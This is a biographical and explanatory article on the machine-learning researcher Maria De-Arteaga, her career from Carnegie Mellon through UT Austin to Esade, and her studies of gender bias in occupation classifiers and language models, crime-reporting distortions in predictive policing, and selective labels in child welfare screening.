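# Maria De-Arteaga: career and research, from Carnegie Mellon to UT Austin and Esade

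## Career, honours and collaborators

Maria De-Arteaga is a Colombian machine-learning researcher who studies algorithmic fairness and how people make decisions with the help of algorithms. She is an associate professor in the department for data, analytics, technology and AI at Esade, a business school in Barcelona. She joined Esade for the 2025-26 academic year from the University of Texas at Austin, where she had been an assistant professor at the McCombs School of Business since July 2020. When Esade announced her appointment, it also listed "human-AI augmentation" among her subjects. She uses "augmentation" to mean building an algorithm into a decision so that the expert who consults it decides better.

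Much of this research concerns classifiers, which are models that learn from labelled examples how to assign new cases to categories. For example, a developer might collect many short professional biographies and label each with the person's occupation. The model learns statistical regularities that connect the words to the occupations, and the developer can then use it to guess the occupation behind a new biography. In other settings the label, which is the answer the model learns to predict, may be a diagnosis, a past hiring decision or a crime report. De-Arteaga likes to describe the field in similarly plain terms. "Behind all the mysticism are math and statistics," she told Huber (2021), in *Machine Learning for Social Good*, a profile for UT Austin.

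Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated predictions affect different groups and individuals, and how to reduce unjust differences. The field exists because a classifier can be right about most people but wrong much more often for one group than another, a difference that overall accuracy doesn't show.

### Mathematics and journalism

De-Arteaga studied mathematics at the Universidad Nacional de Colombia in Bogotá while working as an investigative journalist, according to *Fighting Bias in Machine Learning*, an interview with her published by the McCombs School of Business. She completed the degree in 2013. As a reporter, she wrote about sexual violence in El Salvador, the dangers that social leaders face in Colombia, and crime and algorithms, according to the 2024 version of her former McCombs faculty profile, *Maria De-Arteaga*.

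De-Arteaga turned towards data mining while investigating a highway that Brazil had built through the Amazon rainforest to reach a Pacific port. She was reading hundreds of contracts and spreadsheets, looking for differences between the work promised and the work delivered. According to Huber, she was working remotely from Madrid when she realised that machine learning could find the irregularities faster. She did find inconsistencies, and further reporting revealed environmental damage and rising violent crime along the route.

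She told a looser version of the story, set in her undergraduate years, in a 2022 podcast interview for AIhub's *New voices in AI*. She recalled that a mathematics student who spends her working hours staring at an Excel sheet will eventually think that "there has to be a better way of discovering these patterns". The motive is the same in both accounts, though the setting differs. She came to machine learning as a reporter with more rows of data than she could read, and she told AIhub that finding patterns in data and putting them to use still excited her most. By then, the user she had in mind was an expert with a decision to make.

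### Carnegie Mellon, 2014 to 2020

Before graduate school, De-Arteaga worked as a data science researcher, according to *Maria De-Arteaga*, a biography from the University of Illinois' Rising Stars programme for young academics. She entered Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in August 2014 and took a master's degree in machine learning in 2017. She left in May 2020 with a joint doctorate in machine learning and public policy from the Machine Learning Department and Heinz College, the university's school of public policy and information systems.

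Her early PhD projects included a model that used brain signals to predict whether a patient would come out of a coma and a search for patterns in reports of sexual violence in El Salvador. She told McCombs School of Business that the results were encouraging, but that each time she and her colleagues considered putting a system to use, they worried it might overburden some population or leave another without help. She turned her research to that concern and has focused on it since.

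Her two advisers approached such systems differently. Artur Dubrawski works at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and leads the Auton Lab. On his university staff page, *Artur W. Dubrawski*, he describes his interest as intelligent systems that "work, are useful, and make economic sense", and lists public health, food safety, nuclear safety and the condition of equipment as his areas. His lab writes in *Application Areas* that the most useful ideas in machine learning come from frequent contact with the constraints of a particular field, and it includes health care among the fields it works in.

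Alexandra Chouldechova is a statistician who studies fairness and accountability in data-driven decision systems, mainly in criminal justice and human services. According to a University of Washington speaker biography, she is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, on leave from a chair at Heinz College. She also served on a Pittsburgh task force on public algorithms.

De-Arteaga's dissertation, *Machine Learning in High-Stakes Settings: Risks and Opportunities*, belongs to both traditions. It takes from Dubrawski's side the premise that a prediction is worth making only if a doctor or a caseworker can act on it, and from Chouldechova's the requirement to work out who gets hurt when a model is wrong or accurately predicts the wrong thing. Together, these raise the question of whether decisions improve when people use the model, which neither an accuracy test nor a fairness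 audit of the model alone can answer.

In an earlier summary of the project, which Microsoft Research published when it gave her a grant in 2018, De-Arteaga named three obstacles. Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for cases in which a person made a particular decision. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge has released that defendant. Unobservables are facts that the decision-maker had but the data lack, such as how frightened a caller sounded. Omitted payoff bias arises when a model predicts one outcome but the decision-maker also cares about others. De-Arteaga wrote that if developers ignored these obstacles, the results could include systemic bias, self-fulfilling prophecies and a loss of human trust in the systems. Most of her later research addresses one of these obstacles.

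De-Arteaga interned at Microsoft Research twice during her doctorate, at Redmond in 2017 and at the New England laboratory in 2018. Several of her collaborators on her best-known fairness papers worked for Microsoft.

Also in 2017 she co-founded Machine Learning for the Developing World (ML4D), an annual workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. She helped lead it for five years. Its participants have discussed the use of machine learning in developing communities, sustainability and preparation for disease outbreaks. The December 2020 meeting, held during the coronavirus pandemic, focused on resilience to future crises. Huber gives the example of software that compares a photograph of a patient's skin with a large collection of medical images, which could help someone decide whether to make a long and expensive journey to a hospital.

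De-Arteaga was wary of such examples even while she promoted the field. She pointed out that most of the technology had been designed for wealthy nations, and that solutions that "look very shiny on paper" often changed nothing in practice. Failed projects also use up scarce money. She also worried that multinational companies would test new products in countries with little regulation. Her remedy was to design each project around its local context, which is slower and makes for a less appealing story.

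### Austin, 2020 to 2025

De-Arteaga joined the Department of Information, Risk and Operations Management at McCombs in July 2020. She became a core member of the university's Machine Learning Laboratory and a researcher in Good Systems, a UT Austin programme on artificial intelligence designed around human values. In autumn 2020 she chaired the programme of that year's Global Analytics Summit on the ethics of AI, which Good Systems co-sponsored.

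She taught courses on programming and on AI ethics. Her machine-learning research fit her business school department, which studied decisions and information systems, and she advised doctoral students both there and in computer science. Soumyajit Gupta, a computer scientist, finished his PhD with her as an adviser, and Jakob Schoeffer worked with her as a postdoctoral researcher. Since moving to Spain, she has continued to co-advise two Austin students, Terry Neumann and Yunyi Li.

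By 2022 she was describing her research to AIhub as two streams, algorithmic fairness and human-algorithm collaboration. In the fairness stream, she describes a harm and then looks for a response. The response may be a better algorithm or advice to the institution not to use that type of algorithm for that type of decision, and she regarded such advice as an ordinary research result. As an example of the collaboration stream, she cited her study of a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where she could observe how call workers treated a faulty risk score.

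In the same interview, De-Arteaga, who had previously checked contracts against deliveries for a living, blamed her own profession for much of the public confusion about AI. She argued that misleading claims in the press usually start as exaggerations by researchers or companies and are seldom introduced by reporters. In medicine, she said, a team that sets out to cure cancer but develops a drug with a much narrower effect must report the narrower effect. She thought AI had no such settled habit. She made this criticism before ChatGPT was released later that year.

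CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* have consulted De-Arteaga on bias in AI. The McCombs School of Business lists keynotes she has given at a Harvard data science conference, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Facebook, a UNESCO conference session and the Colombian Mathematical Congress.

Her main service to the profession has been at FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency and the principal meeting of her field. She co-chaired diversity and inclusion there in 2021 and 2022 and sat on the executive committee from 2022 to 2025. Chouldechova has also served on the committee. Funding is a sensitive matter for FAccT because the conference examines technology companies and many of its researchers take funding from them. In the conference's *EC Funding Disclosure* (2022), De-Arteaga and the other committee members disclosed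 their funding for the previous three years and declared that no employer or funder had instructed them on committee decisions.

### The move to Esade

De-Arteaga announced in August 2025 that she was leaving the United States for Esade, which hired ten new professors that year. She moved from assistant to associate professor and joined one of the school's two newly created departments, which covers data, analytics, technology and AI. In January 2026 she became an associate editor of the *INFORMS Journal on Data Science*, a journal of the main American society for operations research and management science.

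### Honours and funding

De-Arteaga won her first notable prize, the Innovation Award on Data Science, at the Data for Policy conference in 2016, two years into her PhD. UN Women and the United Nations' data initiative, Global Pulse, later featured her work in *Gender Equality and Big Data*, a report on making gender data visible.

In 2018 De-Arteaga received the Microsoft dissertation grant for a project then called *Quantifying and Mitigating Risks of Algorithmic Decision Support*. The company offered up to $25,000 each to doctoral candidates from groups under-represented in computing, to help them finish their theses, and chose eleven from almost 200 proposals. Microsoft Research described her project as work on the criminal justice system. Her own summary also included child welfare and health care, and she went on to publish more on those two fields than on the courts.

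In 2019 she shared the Best Thematic Paper award at NAACL, a leading conference on language technology, for *What's in a Name?* The paper presents a method that uses only people's names to reduce race and gender bias in an occupation classifier. NAACL's *Best Paper Awards* lists ten authors, with Alexey Romanov first and De-Arteaga second. The committee chose from papers that reviewers and chairs had nominated. It also gave that year's best long paper award to the paper on BERT, a Google language model that much of the field later relied on.

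De-Arteaga received Google's Award for Inclusion Research in October 2020, three months after she started at UT Austin. The programme funds academic work on technology that addresses the needs of under-represented populations. Saei (2020) reported in *Announcing the Recipients of the 2020 Award for Inclusion Research* that Google picked 16 proposals from more than 100 applications. De-Arteaga's was titled "Who is Most Likely to Advocate for this Case? A Machine Learning Approach".

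She also holds an R01 grant from the US National Institutes of Health, the agency's standard award for a substantial research project and a rare honour in a business school. Her McCombs School of Business profile gave the date as 2021-22 in an earlier version and 2022 in a later one. Neither version names the project, though her medical papers from those years deal with recovery after cardiac arrest.

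De-Arteaga also received several smaller awards while at Austin. In 2021 she received a grant from the university's Machine Learning Laboratory and a runner-up prize for best paper at the Workshop on Information Technologies and Systems. A paper she wrote with the doctoral student Ruijiang Gao won the best student paper award at the Conference on Information Systems and Technology in 2022. In 2024 she received an honourable mention at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

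The most recent prize came in October 2025, when the information systems section of INFORMS named *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* a runner-up for its best paper award. Large language models (LLMs) are the technology behind chatbots, and some researchers have begun to use them in place of human survey respondents. AAAI, one of the oldest general conferences on AI, accepted the paper a month after the award.

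### Collaborators

De-Arteaga rarely publishes alone, and her co-authors vary by subject. Her collaborators on the fairness of occupation classifiers came largely from Microsoft Research. Hanna Wallach and Adam Kalai, both computer scientists then at the company, were among her co-authors on the NAACL paper, as was Chouldechova. Kalai later worked with her, Myra Cheng and Lester Mackey on a study of "social norm bias", a model's tendency to favour or penalise people within a group according to how closely they fit gendered or other norms.

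Maytal Saar-Tsechansky, a colleague at McCombs, has worked with De-Arteaga on flawed labels and on fairness in business. With Yunyi Li, they studied how paying for more training data can make bias worse when an organisation has not noticed that the labels are biased. De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky also wrote a 2022 survey with Stefan Feuerriegel on algorithmic fairness in business analytics, for a management audience that had given the topic less attention than computer scientists had.

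Matthew Lease, also at UT Austin, is De-Arteaga's main collaborator in research on toxic speech online. In 2023, they published a method with Gupta and Sooyong Lee for detecting abuse aimed at particular demographic groups. Abuse of one group may read differently from abuse of another, so a detector trained on all abuse together can work poorly for some groups. The McCombs School of Business promoted a tool for addressing toxic speech that balances accuracy against fairness to all groups in *De-Arteaga, Maria*, its list of news stories on her research.

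De-Arteaga's collaborator on the medical papers is Jonathan Elmer, a physician at the University of Pittsburgh who treats patients after cardiac arrest. They have written about self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation, where a forecast that a patient will not wake can lead doctors to end treatment, which makes the forecast come true. They also worked with Dubrawski, Vincent Jeanselme and Sarah Perman on a study of differences in where women and men go when they leave hospital after a cardiac arrest. The work depends on Elmer because a computer scientist with only the hospital's records cannot easily tell a patient who could not recover from one whose treatment stopped too soon.

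She and Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon, who studies how people work with AI, have tested whether it helps to prompt decision-makers to think about information they have that is unavailable to the model. Her thesis addressed the problem of such unobservables, which this work examines as a possible advantage for the human.

De-Arteaga's collaboration with the philosopher Sina Fazelpour is her furthest from engineering. People in AI often call for more diversity among those who build the systems without saying what they mean by it or how it would help. In a 2021 tutorial at FAccT and a paper for *Big Data & Society*, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga drew on the philosophy of science, sociology and organisational research to distinguish the different meanings of diversity and trace how each might affect a machine-learning system.

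## How occupation classifiers can widen gender gaps

Recruiters who search the web for candidates often have to work out a person's occupation from their personal page. A classifier can do this for thousands of pages at once, but a surgeon it labels a nurse may never hear about a surgeon's job. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), De-Arteaga's best-known study, measured whether such mistakes affect one gender more than the other. It found that the gender in the minority in an occupation usually fares worse. The paper's nine authors included researchers from Microsoft and LinkedIn.

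### The biographies and the gap

The researchers built their dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that opened with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, kept the 28 most common occupations and removed duplicates. This gave them 397,340 English biographies, ranging from 118,400 of professors to 1,406 of rappers. People usually write such biographies in the third person, so the researchers could infer each subject's gender from the pronouns.

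The first sentence of each biography states the occupation, so the researchers removed it and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. In their example of an invented nurse, Nancy Lee, the classifier receives only the statements that she graduated from Lehigh University with honours and has experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes.

The researchers turned the text into numbers in three ways. The first, a "bag of words", records which words appear and ignores their order. The second used word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, which the researchers averaged across each biography. The third was a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in sequence and learns how much weight to give each one. They ran every version with the full text and again after deleting first names, pronouns and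 titles such as "Mrs". They set aside 99,335 biographies for testing.

A classifier's true positive rate (TPR) for an occupation is the share of people in that occupation whom it classifies correctly. The TPR gender gap is the women's rate minus the men's, so a negative gap means that the classifier misses a larger share of women than of men.

In the test data, 14.6% of the surgeons were women. The bag-of-words classifier, using the full text, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. At these rates, in a group of 10,000 surgeons with the same gender split, it would identify about 796 of the 1,460 women and 6,063 of the 8,540 men. Women would then make up 11.6% of the surgeons identified, down from 14.6% of the whole group.

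De-Arteaga and her co-authors call this a compounding imbalance, in which an underrepresented group makes up an even smaller share of the people correctly selected. They proved that it happens whenever the underrepresented group has the lower TPR. The classifier in effect multiplies the ratio of women to men by the ratio of women's TPR to men's. For surgeons, that second ratio is 54.5 ÷ 71, or about 0.77, so women make up a smaller share of the surgeons correctly identified than of all surgeons in the data.

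If the surgeons found in one round became the whole pool for the next, and the two rates stayed fixed, women's share would fall to 9.2% after the second round and 7.2% after the third. The researchers simulated ten rounds with the neural network and let the gap follow the pattern across the 28 occupations, in which a smaller minority has a larger gap. Each drop in the minority's share therefore widened the gap, which reduced the share further.

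The correlation between women's share of an occupation and the TPR gender gap was strong, at 0.85 for the bag of words, 0.86 for the embeddings and 0.82 for the neural network. The classifiers also missed men more often than women in occupations where most workers are women.

De-Arteaga and colleagues drew on an argument from political philosophy that people have a duty not to cause harm by acting on earlier injustices in ways that make them worse. On this view, the classifier compounds an injustice when it widens an imbalance that past discrimination produced. Establishing that discrimination produced the imbalance requires evidence about its history as well as the arithmetic.

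### Removing names and pronouns

An employer's obvious remedy is to delete the words that reveal gender. To test how much those words affected the predictions, the researchers removed first names from the test biographies and swapped pronouns and titles for those of the other gender, changing nothing else. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the bag of words, 12.2% with the embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network. For example, the bag-of-words classifier labelled some female surgeons as professors or physicians, and as surgeons only after "she" became "he".

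Training without names and pronouns reduced the gender gaps and left accuracy roughly unchanged. But the gaps' correlations with existing imbalances fell only to 0.74 for the bag of words, 0.71 for the embeddings and 0.74 for the neural network, and the gaps remained large in some occupations.

The remaining text still carried information about gender. The researchers took a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation and trained another classifier to predict gender from the stripped biographies. It was right 65.5% of the time with the bag of words and 68.2% with the neural network, compared with 50% by chance. The most revealing words included "women", "husband" and "mother". The neural network that predicted occupation also put more weight on "women" after the pronouns were removed. The researchers compare the problem to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the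 sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal gender unless the floor is carpeted.

Some of the gap may also arise because women and men with the same job title specialise in different things. A classifier could miss a female surgeon because her field has an unusual vocabulary. She would still lose the opportunity, but the remedy would be different. The paper also acknowledges that sorting people by "he" and "she" leaves out anyone who fits neither category.

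A bigger limitation is that no employer used these classifiers to hire anyone, and the simulation removes every missed candidate from the next round. Real candidates can still apply directly or hear about a job from a friend. The study shows a bias and the effect it would have if employers relied on the output, but it cannot be used to estimate how many women would miss out on a job.

### Penalising what a name predicts

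Later in 2019, Romanov, De-Arteaga and their colleagues tried to reduce the bias during training. Their paper, *What's in a Name?*, won the NAACL award. They wanted a method that did not require data on anyone's race or gender, because employers often lack that data and the law may limit its use even for reducing bias. Names were a promising substitute. When the researchers sorted name embeddings into 12 clusters, one contained mostly Asian names and another mostly women's.

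Training normally adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The researchers added a second term:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × name penalty

The setting λ controls how much the penalty counts. The penalty is based on the probability that the classifier gives to each person's true occupation. One version calculates the size of the covariance between that probability and the embedding of the person's name within each occupation, then averages the results over occupations. For example, if the classifier were more confident about surgeons called Michael than surgeons called Mary, the covariance would move away from zero and the loss would rise. Another version sorts the names into clusters and penalises differences in average confidence between clusters within each occupation. Both versions use names only in training, so an employer can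 run the finished classifier without them.

The researchers tested the method on the biographies and on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The table gives the root mean square of the TPR gender gaps, an average in which large gaps count for more. It includes only the penalised version with the smallest gap in each case. The last column gives the average TPR across occupations or income classes.

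| Data | Gap without penalty | Gap with penalty | Average TPR without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.299 | 0.163 | 0.795, 0.790 |
| Biographies, full text | 0.173 | 0.165 | 0.788, 0.781 |
| Biographies, no names or pronouns | 0.111 | 0.107 | 0.785, 0.782 |

On Adult, the penalty cut the gender gap by almost half with little loss of performance, and the equivalent race gap fell from 0.120 to 0.080. But Adult was a favourable test. Its records include each person's race and sex but no names, so the researchers had to generate first names to match. A larger λ reduced the gender gap to 0.046 but lowered the average TPR by 7.3%. Removing the gap entirely would have left the classifier no better than chance.

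The penalty worked much less well on the biographies. It reduced the gap in the full text by less than a twentieth, while deleting names and pronouns reduced it by more than a third. The researchers suspected overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. With a vocabulary of over 11,000 words, the classifier could satisfy the penalty on the training biographies without treating new ones more equally. In one case the gap was 0.05 on the training data and 0.112 on the test data.

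### Which women a correction helps

A method that eliminated the gap could still treat some women worse than others. *Social Norm Bias* (Cheng, De-Arteaga, Mackey and Kalai, 2021) examines whether women in male-dominated occupations score higher when their biographies read more like men's.

To measure how feminine or masculine a biography reads, they first trained a "norm scorer" to predict from the text, without names or pronouns, whether the subject was "she" or "he". They weighted the data so that the scorer couldn't succeed just by recognising typically female or male jobs. Its predictions were correct 68% of the time, and its word weights correlated at 0.68 with people's ratings of how gendered the words are.

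Within each occupation, they then ranked the women by this score and by the probability the classifier gave their true occupation, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. In male-dominated jobs it tended to be negative, meaning that women who wrote in a more masculine way tended to get higher probabilities. The more an occupation leaned towards one gender, the more its classifier tended to favour that gender's style. UT Austin's *Algorithms That Adjust for Worker Race, Gender Still Show Biases* gives the example of "empowerment", which the algorithm associated with women. It was less likely to recognise female surgeons who used the word.

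Common corrections do not change this ranking. Suppose a classifier gives three female surgeons probabilities of 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3 of being surgeons, with the highest going to the woman whose biography reads most like a man's. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier identifies only her as a surgeon. An employer can lower the cut-off for women to 0.4, which adds the second woman and narrows the gap with men, but the women stay in the same order and the classifier still misses the third. As De-Arteaga told UT Austin, the women who gain are "those who most adhere to the social norms of the majority".

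As expected, adjusting the cut-offs brought the TPR gender gap to zero for all three types of text representation. The overall measure of social norm bias, which ranges up to 1, stayed at 0.80 for the bag of words and 0.85 for embeddings, the same as without correction. Methods that change the training can alter the ranking. The most effective one trained the classifier against a second model, which was trained to infer gender from the classifier's predictions. It cut the measure to 0.41 for the bag of words and 0.55 for embeddings, but left larger TPR gaps than the other corrections did for the same type of text representation.

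These numbers depend on the norm scorer. Many models can separate "she" from "he" equally well and still rank individual women differently, so Cheng and Mackey present the measure as a diagnostic aid. They also built stricter scorers that left out words relevant to each occupation, since it is reasonable for "computer" to count towards "software engineer". With these scorers, the measure after cut-off adjustment fell from 0.80 to 0.52 for the bag of words and from 0.85 to 0.60 for embeddings. For BERT, the most advanced model in the study, it fell from 0.46 to about zero. The study therefore provides good evidence of social norm bias in the simpler classifiers but only weak evidence of it in BERT.

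### Language models as readers and writers

The classifiers in these three papers are now dated. A recruiter today is more likely to use a large language model, which can predict an occupation without being trained on the biographies.

Tests of such models still show the old pattern. For *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025), An, Baumler and colleagues inserted 470 first names into the same biographies and asked four small open models for the occupation. More feminine names made one version of Meta's Llama-3.1 less likely to recognise pastors and more likely to recognise dietitians. Given a biography of a pastor who wrote devotional books for sports fans, the model answered "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan and "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Khadijah. Since only the name changed, differences in specialisation cannot explain the result.

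*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) found that Llama-3.1 named the right occupation for 76.4% of the women and 69.2% of the men. Gaps within individual occupations could be far larger, and their root mean square was 28.5 percentage points. One of the paper's proposed corrections reduced this to 6.5 points and lowered accuracy by about one point.

For *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70b write biographies of people in 63 occupations, using prompts that did not mention gender. They inferred each person's gender from pronouns and titles and compared the results with US labour statistics. On average the models produced more women than men, even in male-dominated occupations. In many occupations where women already predominate, their share was higher in the biographies than in the labour statistics, often above 90%.

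For each occupation, the researchers then listed the words that distinguished the models' descriptions of these women from those of the men. They made similar lists from texts in which they had asked for a woman or a man, and used word embeddings to measure how close the lists were. In every occupation and model they analysed, the women generated without a request for gender resembled those generated on request, and the same was true of the men. For engineers, GPT-4o-mini's distinguishing words included "empowered" for women and "startup" and "technical" for men. The resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5.

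To look for stereotypes, Mickel and colleagues grouped the distinguishing words into 1,500 clusters and found that 1,346 were at least 50% more common for one gender. A high count was to be expected, because they had selected the words for differing by gender. Better evidence comes from the 30 lopsided clusters that recurred in at least three occupations for every model. Those more common for women included words about empathy, yoga, diversity and inspiration, while sports words were more common for men. Many of the words are complimentary, but Mickel and colleagues object to the pattern because it makes advocating for diversity look like women's work and attributes women's success to individual effort.

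Other audits support the finding about the number of women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten models wrote stories about 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men made up that share in only five. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) also found women modestly overrepresented on average across 41 occupations, but men overrepresented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. The balance also varies between models. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared 12 models and found GPT-5 nano among the most balanced and GPT-5 mini much less balanced.

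The reason the numbers shifted is less clear. Mickel and her co-authors suspected that companies had deliberately increased the representation of women. However, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports that a base model, one that has not yet been fine-tuned, already gave women more than their real share in nearly all of 84 occupations. For that model at least, fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation.

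Developers may also train further models on generated text, which would create a new version of the loop De-Arteaga simulated in 2019. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses the 28 occupations and their TPR gaps to study how bias grows in models trained on synthetic text.

### "The risk of compounding inequality"

When UT Austin asked De-Arteaga in 2023 for the most pressing ethical concern about AI and society, she named "the risk of compounding inequality." She was referring to high-stakes decisions such as hiring and allocating public resources. She also mentioned the underpaid labour behind generative models and these models' effect on the future of work.

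Her research on biographies provides solid support for the hiring part of that answer. It identifies a mechanism, shows that deleting names and pronouns doesn't remove it, and finds that closing the average gap can still leave some women at a disadvantage. Later tests suggest that the problem persists when language models read biographies. When the models write biographies, they reverse the imbalance in many male-dominated occupations and exaggerate it in many female-dominated ones.

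Her claim that this is the most pressing concern is a judgement about priorities, and these studies do not compare it with other dangers. They also do not follow real candidates through successive rounds of automated screening, which would be necessary to observe inequality compounding in a labour market.

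## What training data fail to record

A company that buys a hiring tool wants to know which candidates would do well in the job, but a tool trained on the company's past decisions predicts whom the company would probably have hired. De-Arteaga told AIhub that her research centers on this gap between the question people think they are asking an algorithm and the one it answers. In her studies of occupation classifiers, the labels were sound and the harm came from unequal errors. In the work described here, the labels are missing or record something other than what the user cares about, so a model can predict its labels accurately and still mislead the person who relies on it.

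### Crimes that victims do not report

De-Arteaga encountered this problem early in her doctorate. In *Discovery of complex anomalous patterns of sexual violence in El Salvador* (2017), she and Dubrawski searched nine years of reported rapes for unusual patterns in place and time. They found that underage victims in the east of the country named their boyfriends as the perpetrators at unusually high rates. They proposed running such analyses in real time so that police and policymakers could respond to new patterns early.

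De-Arteaga later told the McCombs School of Business that the results could have informed sex education, but the method could find patterns only among victims who reported. Others often stayed silent because they distrusted the authorities who collected the data, in many cases with good reason. A well-meant programme built on those data might therefore neglect people whom the same institutions had already failed. A better algorithm would not have helped, because these victims were not in the data.

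She returned to the question in a study of predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. Earlier research had shown that software trained on arrests can create a feedback loop, because police make more arrests where they patrol and those arrests lead to more patrols. Developers replied that their systems used victims' reports instead. De-Arteaga doubted that this solved the problem, because her own attempts to report a robbery to the police had failed.

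Suppose two districts each have 1,000 crimes a year. Victims report 40% of them in the first district and 20% in the second, so police records show 400 crimes and 200. A model trained on those records would rate the first district twice as dangerous. If the police patrolled every district with at least 300 recorded crimes, the first would need 750 actual crimes to qualify and the second would need 1,500.

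*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested how far real differences in reporting could distort predictive policing. It used the Bogotá chamber of commerce's survey of about 10,000 people in the city's 19 urban districts. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of those victims had told the police.

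No database contains the crimes that nobody reported, so the researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey. This gave them one dataset with every simulated crime and another with only the reported ones. They trained the same type of model on each, similar to the one sold by the American company PredPol. It borrows from earthquake research the idea that one event makes others nearby more likely for a while:

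expected crime at a place and time = background rate + effects of earlier crimes nearby

Each effect fades with distance and time. The model divided the city into one-kilometre squares and, for each of 189 days, picked the 50 with the highest forecasts as hot spots. The researchers repeated the whole simulation 50 times.

The model trained on all crimes chose about the right number of hot spots in every district. The model trained on reported crimes shifted them towards districts where victims report more. Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in the survey and the lowest reporting rate, 13%. The model placed 20.4% of the correct number of hot spots there. In Kennedy, where victims reported 28% of crimes, it placed 126.1% of the correct number, or about three too many a day. To become a hot spot, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where reporting was low, needed on average 2.7 times as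 much actual crime as a square in Kennedy.

Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in many districts close to the true number, but did not necessarily place them in the right squares. This correction raises every forecast in a district by the same proportion, so it does not identify the squares where the most crimes went unreported. To fix that, the city would need to survey hundreds of small areas separately.

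Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while the districts with too many hot spots were middle-class or working-class, so the distortion did not simply favour the rich.

The study is good evidence for the mechanism because the researchers' model had nearly the same form as the process that generated the crimes, which leaves differences in reporting as the main explanation for the errors. The study cannot show how many patrols Bogotá would misdirect in practice, because the simulation leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols and the survey recorded where victims lived, which may not be where the crimes happened.

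Some later work still leaves these differences out. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) applied a single reporting rate to every neighbourhood in Baltimore and lists this among its limitations. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a more cautious use of the data. It compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas, which can flag records that need a closer look, but does not estimate the missing crimes.

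### Outcomes that depend on a decision

Police records depend on which crimes victims report. In other settings, the outcomes recorded depend on decisions by the professionals a model is meant to help. De-Arteaga had identified this problem, known as selective labels, as an obstacle in her thesis project. She studied it with records from the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where she also examined how workers responded to faulty risk scores.

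The hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year. For each one, a worker decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. The county gives these workers a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from the home. The records used to train such a model contain that outcome only for calls that a worker sent for investigation.

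De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* how this changes what a model estimates. The county wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of removal (Y = 1) given its records on the family (X). A model trained on investigated calls has learned only about families that a worker decided to investigate (D = 1), so it estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) instead.

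Statisticians often correct a lopsided sample by weighting it. If workers investigate one in four calls of a certain type, each investigated call can count four times to make up for the three with no outcome. But if workers never investigate a certain type of call, there are no outcomes to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that experts often create such gaps because they reject the clearest cases every time. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail.

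They proposed using the experts' consistent decisions to fill in the missing labels. This made little difference to overall performance on hotline data drawn from 83,311 referrals. There were few calls that the workers would almost certainly have screened out, so the method had few labels to add.

The hotline data have another defect, which would remain even if the county investigated every call. De-Arteaga calls it the construct gap, the mismatch between what a decision-maker cares about and the recorded outcome a model predicts. A hotline worker wants to know whether a child is at serious risk. Many children at risk stay at home while the family receives other help, but a model trained to predict removals treats them the same as children who were never in danger. If workers judged calls by the likelihood of removal, the agency might focus on families whose children it would remove and neglect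 others it could have supported.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) compares this with a health-care algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. In the United States, Black patients often cost less than equally ill white patients. The algorithm could therefore rank a healthier white patient above a sicker Black one, even if it predicted costs well.

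### Learning from experts where they agree

In the same paper, the researchers try to narrow the construct gap using the county's existing data on workers' past decisions. They first train a model to predict whether a worker would investigate a call, then select the calls for which the model gives one decision a probability above 95%. If its probabilities are accurate, workers made that decision on at least 95% of those calls.

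This apparent agreement could still come from one person's habits. Only one worker assesses each call, and someone who always works nights may receive an unusual mix of calls and treat them in a particular way. The researchers check for this with influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a prediction would change if some of the training data counted slightly more. For each worker and each call, they calculate:

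influence = (1 ÷ number of calls the worker assessed) × rate of change in the prediction as those calls gain weight

A call stays in the agreed set if enough workers share the influence and most of it pushes towards the predicted decision. It also stays if every worker's influence is negligible. Otherwise, the researchers drop it.

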